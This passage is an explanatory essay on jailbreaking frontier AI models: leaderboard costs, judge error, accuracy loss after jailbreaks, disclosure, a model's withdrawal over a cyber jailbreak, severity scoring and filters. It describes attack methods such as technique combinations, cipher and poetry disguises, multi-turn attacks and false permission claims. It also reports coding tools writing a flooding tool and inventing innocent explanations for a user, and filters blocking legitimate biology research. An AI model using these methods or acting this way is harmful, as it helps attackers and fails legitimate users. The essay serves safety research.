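| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
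| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table counts a combination if it was universal in at least one of the five areas. An earlier round of tests also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

The two models that resisted the attacks seem to have relied on different layers of defence. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's API blocked all of them before Claude Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's API let through nearly all the chemical requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused them itself. All 360 goals are harmful, so the test doesn't show how often either defence would block a legitimate chemist's requests.

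### How the judge affects the prices

FAR.AI's automated judge agreed with human labels 89% of the time, missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the harmless replies. The researchers initially measured 86% agreement. They then rechecked the 84 attempts on which the human labels and the judge disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels, and changed 18 of the human labels. They didn't recheck the attempts on which both agreed, so this review could only raise the agreement rate.

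Those misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If an attack truly works on a share *x* of the goals, the judge will on average record

0.764x + 0.023(1 − x).

*x* has to be about 98% for that to reach 75%. An attack that works on 90% of goals would score about 69%, so it wouldn't count.

In biology, the judge missed 20 of the 60 true jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, and no attack could be identified as a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models.

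The judge probably isn't the main reason, because some attacks could reach the threshold. The expert's combinations had produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The APIs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests, far more than in most other areas. But a model with no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard may still have been vulnerable to attacks that worked on most of the goals.

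Timm and colleagues say these errors don't affect the ranking of the models, which seems right, but the errors do affect the cost estimates. If the judge missed universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, the real cost of finding one was lower than $58 or $278.

### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cyberattacks alone. The cost for one area can be lower than the overall cost because an attack that works in three areas counts once in each area but only once in the total.

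According to the statement, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked on Grok in every area tested. The technical report doesn't support that, because no combination was universal for Grok in biology and most of the randomly found attacks worked in only one area.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would stop at the first. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate what that attacker would pay. The attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops those that work on fewer than half. Each survivor then gets enough further tries to bring its total to 103, the sample size needed to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

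cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R.

Here *c* is the price of one attempt and *s* is the average chance of passing the first check. *N* is the number of combinations FAR.AI tested, and *W* is the number it would expect to pass both checks, so the attacker tries N/W combinations before finding one that works. *R* raises the cost when the successful combinations are minor variations on each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

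The short first check saves a lot of money. If one combination in ten passes it, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103. The table compares this attacker with one who skips the check.

| Target and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, short check first | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no short check | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
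| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short check first | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no short check | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

Cyberattacks are the most expensive area for Grok here, and the launch statement puts Grok's price in that area at $24. The two methods measure different things, and both assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The figures exclude wages, and the researchers present them as a measure of relative difficulty.

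### Where the $14,000 comes from

When no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula would divide by it. Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule to get a minimum instead. Suppose each combination has a chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak, and *N* independent combinations all fail. The highest *p* that would still produce that result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

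If 1,000 combinations fail, for example, *p* is unlikely to be more than about one in 333. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average. The researchers therefore replace *W* with 3, and the formula gives $14,200.

The $14,200 figure is a minimum for the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the minimum would have doubled without any change to the model. The figure is the same wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including for Grok in biology, so we can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than Grok in that area.

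The minimum also covers only attacks from FAR.AI's own collection. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt to the target's replies, because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

Adaptive attacks can be much cheaper than $14,200. The AI Security Institute ran an automated search that raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5% against Constitutional Classifiers, for about $330. Basic prompting then raised it to 68%. The same method reached 75.6% against GPT-5's input filter for about $210. Neither target was in FAR.AI's test and the scores don't use its 75% rule, so the prices aren't directly comparable. The searches took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, so a developer who watches for unusual activity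 has a good chance of noticing them.

At least one of the two models that resisted the attacks has failed elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models Google and OpenAI have released since July. It combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the November 2026 reports. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average for Gemini and 71 for GPT. A universal jailbreak would be harder to find than these single failures.

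### Expert hours

Some testers measure the search in hours instead of dollars. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but its experts now take much longer to find them in some models. For biological misuse, the time increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

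A ten-hour search would cost around £800 in wages, even at the institute's top salary for staff below its senior leaders (£145,000, or about £80 an hour over a working year of 1,800 hours). The larger obstacle is finding someone who can do it that quickly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says the team has spent two years working on universal jailbreaks with most of the leading developers. A newcomer's search would probably take far longer than theirs.

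The extra protection also covers only some subjects. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that search times are increasing for certain models and certain kinds of harmful request. A developer can therefore report a large improvement in the area it cares about most while its model remains easy to break in others. The 40-fold figure comes from a comparison of one pair of models in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the increase may not be typical.

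FAR.AI's experiment gives a rough idea of how much experience helps. The red-teamer's combinations of techniques worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random combinations. They succeeded about 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert mostly left out techniques that don't help, and didn't uncover new weaknesses, since the areas where the expert did best were largely the ones where random search had also done best.

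Bounties often pay little for expert time. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people shared $7,400. If they spent an average of two hours each, the organisers paid about $7.50 an hour. Many entrants come for the competition or the chance of a job, so the payout is a poor guide to what a contractor would charge for the same work. An unclaimed bounty could mean that the model is secure, or that the people able to break it had better-paid work.

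Hours are most useful as a measure when the same team tests successive models in the same way. They're less useful for comparing teams, because a team with a good collection of old attacks may break a new model in ten minutes, and the total won't include the work it did the year before.

### Are jailbroken answers any good?

These prices don't reflect how useful the answer is. A jailbreak may get a model to comply but also make its answers less accurate, so the shop's chatbot might give out a code with two digits swapped. FAR.AI checked that replies were specific and on topic, but not whether they were correct.

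It's difficult to measure the quality of a jailbroken model's answers with real harmful requests, because few people can tell a good recipe for a weapon from a bad one, and nobody should test one. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models not to answer questions about biology or maths. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school maths problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking the model to add up bombs. To check that the rewriting hadn't made the problems harder, they replaced the bombs with things like unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could still solve.

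They then applied eight jailbreaks and counted the correct answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (B − J) / B,

where *B* is the unrestricted model's accuracy and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% right and a jailbroken one gets 45%, the tax is 50%. Refusals don't count towards *J*, so a weak attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

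The loss of accuracy varied widely, even among jailbreaks that got past the refusals equally often. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying barely reduced accuracy. The two rewriting attacks, PAIR and TAP, caused the largest losses, up to 92% on maths. A rewrite can lose details of the original question, although Nikolić and colleagues also told the attacker model to change only the text around the question. The losses were no smaller for the larger Llama models than for the smaller ones.

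*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 paper by four Anthropic researchers, came to a different conclusion about size. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. The jailbreak that was most effective against Anthropic's filters reduced Opus's accuracy by only about 2%. The researchers recommend that developers stop treating this loss of accuracy as a safeguard.

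Much of the difference between models came from the ciphers that most of these jailbreaks use. Haiku couldn't decode several ciphers that Opus 4.5 could, so it couldn't interpret questions written in them. The inability to decode ciphers may therefore protect a weak model's knowledge by accident, and that protection disappears as models improve.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. The Anthropic researchers used only jailbreaks that a program can apply from a fixed template, which excludes PAIR and TAP, the attacks with the highest tax in 2025. Their result therefore shows that the tax is small for templates on a strong model, but not that it has disappeared for attacks that keep rewriting the request. Neither study measured the tax for a conversational search like Crescendo. It could be small if the gradual conversation leaves the question intact, or large if the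 conversation drifts away from it.

How much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers also depends on the task. Across the Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 with no trained refusals by 40%. A strong model that has been jailbroken is probably still almost as good at supplying a fact, but it may be much worse at carrying out a long project.

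The Anthropic researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak and test. They could pick the best because they knew the right answers. An attacker could choose a wording by practising on harmless questions, but would still have no direct way to check the answer to a harmful one. If only one reply in ten is right, the attacker needs ten replies on average to get a right one, and then has to work out which one it is.

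### What real attackers did

The experiments measure the resources researchers use to find an attack systematically. Criminals seem to need much less. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on the computers of people who used them for fraud, hacking and similar work. Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the logs.

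One of the most common claims users made was that they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, or wrote standing permissions into the notes that their coding tool reads at the start of each session.

One user asked for a program that floods a server with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model asked a few questions and then wrote it. The user turned out to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, apparently other people's. The model objected more strongly as the requests became more suspicious, but it had already supplied a basic working tool. The user had little programming knowledge and had to persuade the model again whenever something broke. In the earlier formula, this failure took almost no effort to find but a lot of effort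 each time it was used.

Another user wanted to email tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The model warned that this was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The user replied that the recipients were former members of his website. The model accepted this without proof and dropped its objection. It also invented an innocent explanation for why the files carried the names of other companies.

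These cases are consistent with a minimum price of $14,200 because the requests were very different. People are allowed to attack servers they own, so many hacking requests are legitimate if the user's claim of ownership is true, which the model usually can't check. FAR.AI tried to exclude such requests from DeepHarm, because a tester can't call an answer a failure if the same question often has an innocent purpose. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence about weapons than about everyday computer crime, where a false claim may be all an attacker needs.

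The logs can't show how often such claims work, because Cisco Talos could study only people whose files it had obtained, and anyone who gave up after a refusal would have left little to find. The report doesn't count refusals or compare models. Cisco also sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the threat, but the logs record specific conversations, which are harder to exaggerate than a success rate.

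When a model refused, one user switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. For someone who can switch models, the cost of breaking the best-defended one matters only if the uncensored one isn't good enough for the job.

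## What happens after a jailbreak is found?

A tester who finds a jailbreak usually reports it privately to the developer. The developer tries to reproduce it, decides how serious it is, changes the safeguards and tests them again. The tester may then publish the findings. Flaws in ordinary software are handled the same way, and researchers often give the company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

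Jailbreaks are harder to reproduce than most software flaws because a model's replies vary at random. Suppose a tester reports a prompt that gets the shop's chatbot to reveal the discount code one time in five. If the developer tries it ten times, there is an 11% chance that it never works, and the developer may dismiss the report as a mistake. It takes 14 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak. Jailbreaks that take a whole conversation are even harder to reproduce, since the chatbot's first reply may differ from the one the tester got, and the tester's next message may then make no sense. A useful report therefore includes the whole conversation, the model's version and settings, and the number of attempts that failed.

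Developers also decide which failures they want reported. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and will notify government officials of significant jailbreaks. But Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting a system prompt, and it publishes its own. If the shop's chatbot ran on Claude, a tester who extracted the discount code from its instructions would have to tell the shop, which could fix this by removing the code.

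### What researchers hold back

Publishing a working jailbreak helps other researchers check the result, but it also helps people who want to misuse the jailbreak. Icaro Lab withheld its handwritten poems. Scale AI filtered its collection of successful human jailbreak conversations before releasing it. FAR.AI described its techniques in general terms and printed shortened replies without the prompts that produced them. Timm and colleagues shared the unredacted transcripts privately with the affected developers.

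Scale AI's choice to share its conversations has helped other researchers most. They have replayed the conversations against newer models and combined the turns into single prompts. Nobody can do this with the poems unless the lab agrees. FAR.AI gave developers the evidence they need for a fix, but outsiders still have to trust its count of successes.

Withholding the exact wording may also protect people less than it seems to. Developers tend to block exact copies of known jailbreaks, but an attacker can reuse the idea in new wording. Icaro Lab may therefore have published the more reusable part of its attack, the idea, and withheld the wording, which developers could block most easily. There is a stronger case for withholding the replies, since correct instructions for a nerve agent stay dangerous after the jailbreak stops working.

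Some findings reach the public through the press. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes transcripts in which chatbots explained how to buy raw genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public places. An AI company had hired one of the scientists in the article, Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test its product before launch. Transcripts like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

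### Testing without permission

Contractors and invited testers have the developer's permission to attempt jailbreaks, but most outsiders don't. Developers' terms of service usually forbid bypassing safeguards, and a research purpose doesn't automatically excuse it. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which ends the test and can cut a researcher off from the model for other work.

A lawsuit or prosecution is less likely but would be much worse. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and it is unclear when typing a forbidden prompt into a public chatbot could count. The Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not protect someone who gets a chatbot to write hate speech, because that may not count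 as finding a security flaw.

In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a safe harbour for people who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. Developers would promise not to sue them or close their accounts. Universities or other outside bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a developer couldn't simply exclude its critics.

Developers have some reason to hesitate, because criminals can also claim their tests are permitted, as some did in the Talos logs. A reporting programme like Anthropic's avoids some of these problems by setting rules in advance, but it covers only certain models and subjects. McGregor and colleagues propose protecting testers even without such a programme, which would cover the remaining models and subjects.

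### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model, three days after Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also gave a small number of security partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company had considered a model with similar abilities too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release in April. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards were now strong enough, though stricter than ideal.

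At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

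The finding came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested less capable models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

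Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

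The government's reasons are harder to judge because most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that administration officials, members of both parties in Congress and researchers all took the new models' capacity for cyberattacks seriously. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over Anthropic's refusal, while it had a Department of Defense contract, to remove limits on using Claude for mass surveillance. Anthropic didn't openly accuse the government of retaliation, and the earlier dispute doesn't prove there was any.

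Anthropic's account also has a weak point. On 12 June the company described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it mentioned the exploit code too, but still called all of it routine defensive work. However, after the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters should block, and that list includes exploit development. The filters therefore seem to have missed something they were meant to block, even if an attacker could have got it elsewhere.

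The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

When the new filter blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix may therefore have changed little for an attacker.

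Anthropic disputed another jailbreak, posted by the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. To prove that a prompt got past both the filters and the model's trained refusal, a tester has to produce the harmful answer, which a responsible tester wouldn't post in public.

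### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was, and the industry had no agreed scale to settle the question. Software security has a widely used scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on facts about the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and doesn't change just because time passes.

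It is harder to give a jailbreak a fixed score. It may work on one attempt in five and only for some requests, and the answer it produces may be wrong. The same answer can help either a defender or an attacker. How much harm it adds depends on what else is available, which changes whenever someone releases a better tool.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Each jailbreak is scored on four axes. The last two columns of the table are a judgement about where two typical attacks would fall.

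| Axis | What raises the score | One prompt, posted online | A long conversation tailored to one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help beyond existing tools, especially for experts | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | High if the wording is reusable | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes little effort or skill with language models | High | Low |
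| Discoverability | Public or easy to find | High | Low if the tester keeps it private |

The conversation's low score for weaponisation may not last. That axis assumes the attacker already has the method, and Ha and colleagues showed that people can often condense a successful conversation into a single prompt. An attacker then needs much less effort, although the model's weakness hasn't changed. Automated search also complicates the scoring, because it may use hundreds of retries but hardly any human effort.

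To rate a jailbreak that uses poetry, the rater has to decide whether the jailbreak is a single poem or the instruction to rewrite requests as poems. A single poem makes one request, so its breadth is low, but the instruction worked across all 12 of AILuminate's hazard categories. Either way, the draft scale covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't apply to a poem about a biological weapon.

The four scores add up to a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes more dangerous when combined with another one, or reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software. Being able to raise the level matters because adding scores can hide a severe problem. A jailbreak that gives experts dangerous new help, but is narrow, awkward to use and secret, could get the same total as a weak one that anyone can use.

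If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Every security scanner can now detect the flaw, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it today would be CJS-0.

Under that rule, the Amazon finding would probably also be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic made a similar argument during the ban and has an obvious interest in a scale that supports its position. The rule is reasonable for a single finding, since blocking something freely available elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But if every developer measures its jailbreaks against what other models will do, none of them has much reason to fix a weakness they all share.

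### Fixes for each kind of attack

The quickest fix is to train a filter on the reported technique, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. To show with reasonable confidence that a filter blocks more than 99% of attempts, a developer needs to test it on at least about 300. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested. A filter that stops one technique may still miss the same idea in different words.

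The usual proposal for countering poems and other disguises is to train models to refuse harmful requests in many different styles. This follows from the theory of mismatched generalisation, but there is little direct evidence that it works. A model that resists one style can still be vulnerable to another, as GPT-5 was to Icaro Lab's tales. Timm and colleagues suggest generating far more varied data by using a program to combine their techniques into millions of test prompts. Developers could then use the results to improve safeguards.

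A model's defences can improve in one area without improving much in others. In a comparison of two versions of Grok, Grok 4.5 resisted the biology attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four areas it had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older model, or more.

For attacks spread over a conversation, the main fix is a filter that checks the whole exchange. The evidence here is better, though it comes from small models. Ma and colleagues' filter caught nearly all of X-Teaming's attacks, but usually only at the second or third message. An attacker could still learn something useful from the first two replies, or split the job between several chats.

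To catch attacks like that, the developer has to keep records and look for patterns in them afterwards. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this has hurt its relations with customers.

**Monitoring the model's reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a separate monitor can read it. If a tester asks the shop's chatbot to spell the discount code backwards to avoid the output filter, the model might write the code normally while working out how to reverse it, and the monitor could catch it there. The monitor could also help catch attacks spread over a conversation, if the model writes in its reasoning that a series of innocent-looking questions is leading to a harmful request.

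Timm and colleagues recommend screening a model's reasoning as well as its input and output, and monitoring its internal activity. But they tested complete systems, so their results can't show how much a reasoning monitor adds. Cisco found that Grok failed about half as often in conversation with reasoning switched on, but this doesn't show a monitor's effect either, because Cisco changed how the model worked and didn't add a monitor.

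### Who gets refused by mistake

Because most requests aren't attacks, even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches every attack but also blocks one harmless request in 1,000. It would block about ten harmless requests for every attack.

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that the filters are still likely to catch a slightly disguised attack. It calls this a safety margin, and the margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model. The filter that followed the Amazon report increased false alarms further, including on harmless programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

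Anthropic set an even wider safety margin in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. A weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions instead. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise filter.

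In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the questions the filter no longer blocks are all harmless, as Anthropic intends, at least 85% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic says the filter still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

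Patients asking about lab results should benefit most from the change. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design to the weaker model, so it isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Legitimate research can look dangerous. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril began with components of snake venom. A separate programme gives verified life scientists access to some Claude models with looser biology filters.

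The researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem when Claude blocked them during a hantavirus outbreak. The August update might not have helped them, because their work could still count as virology. Verification would probably help more, if researchers could get it before an outbreak.

Looser filters also carry risks. Constantin reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade the previous summer, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate".

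### Anthropic pauses new releases

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. By November 2026, Anthropic had decided that its filters weren't good enough for its next models. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

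Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause, which lasts until the filters improve. It is separate from a training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, though Johnson's article treats the two as one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

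A filter that was adequate for Fable 5 could be inadequate for a stronger model, even if attackers bypassed it no more often, because each success would give them more capable help. Capability gain on the draft scale would therefore rise. A wider safety margin might reduce successes, but it would also block more legitimate users.

The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with what Amodei calls employee-like access to its models, which should let them check that decision. Amodei also wants a law requiring frontier developers to have their models tested and audited.
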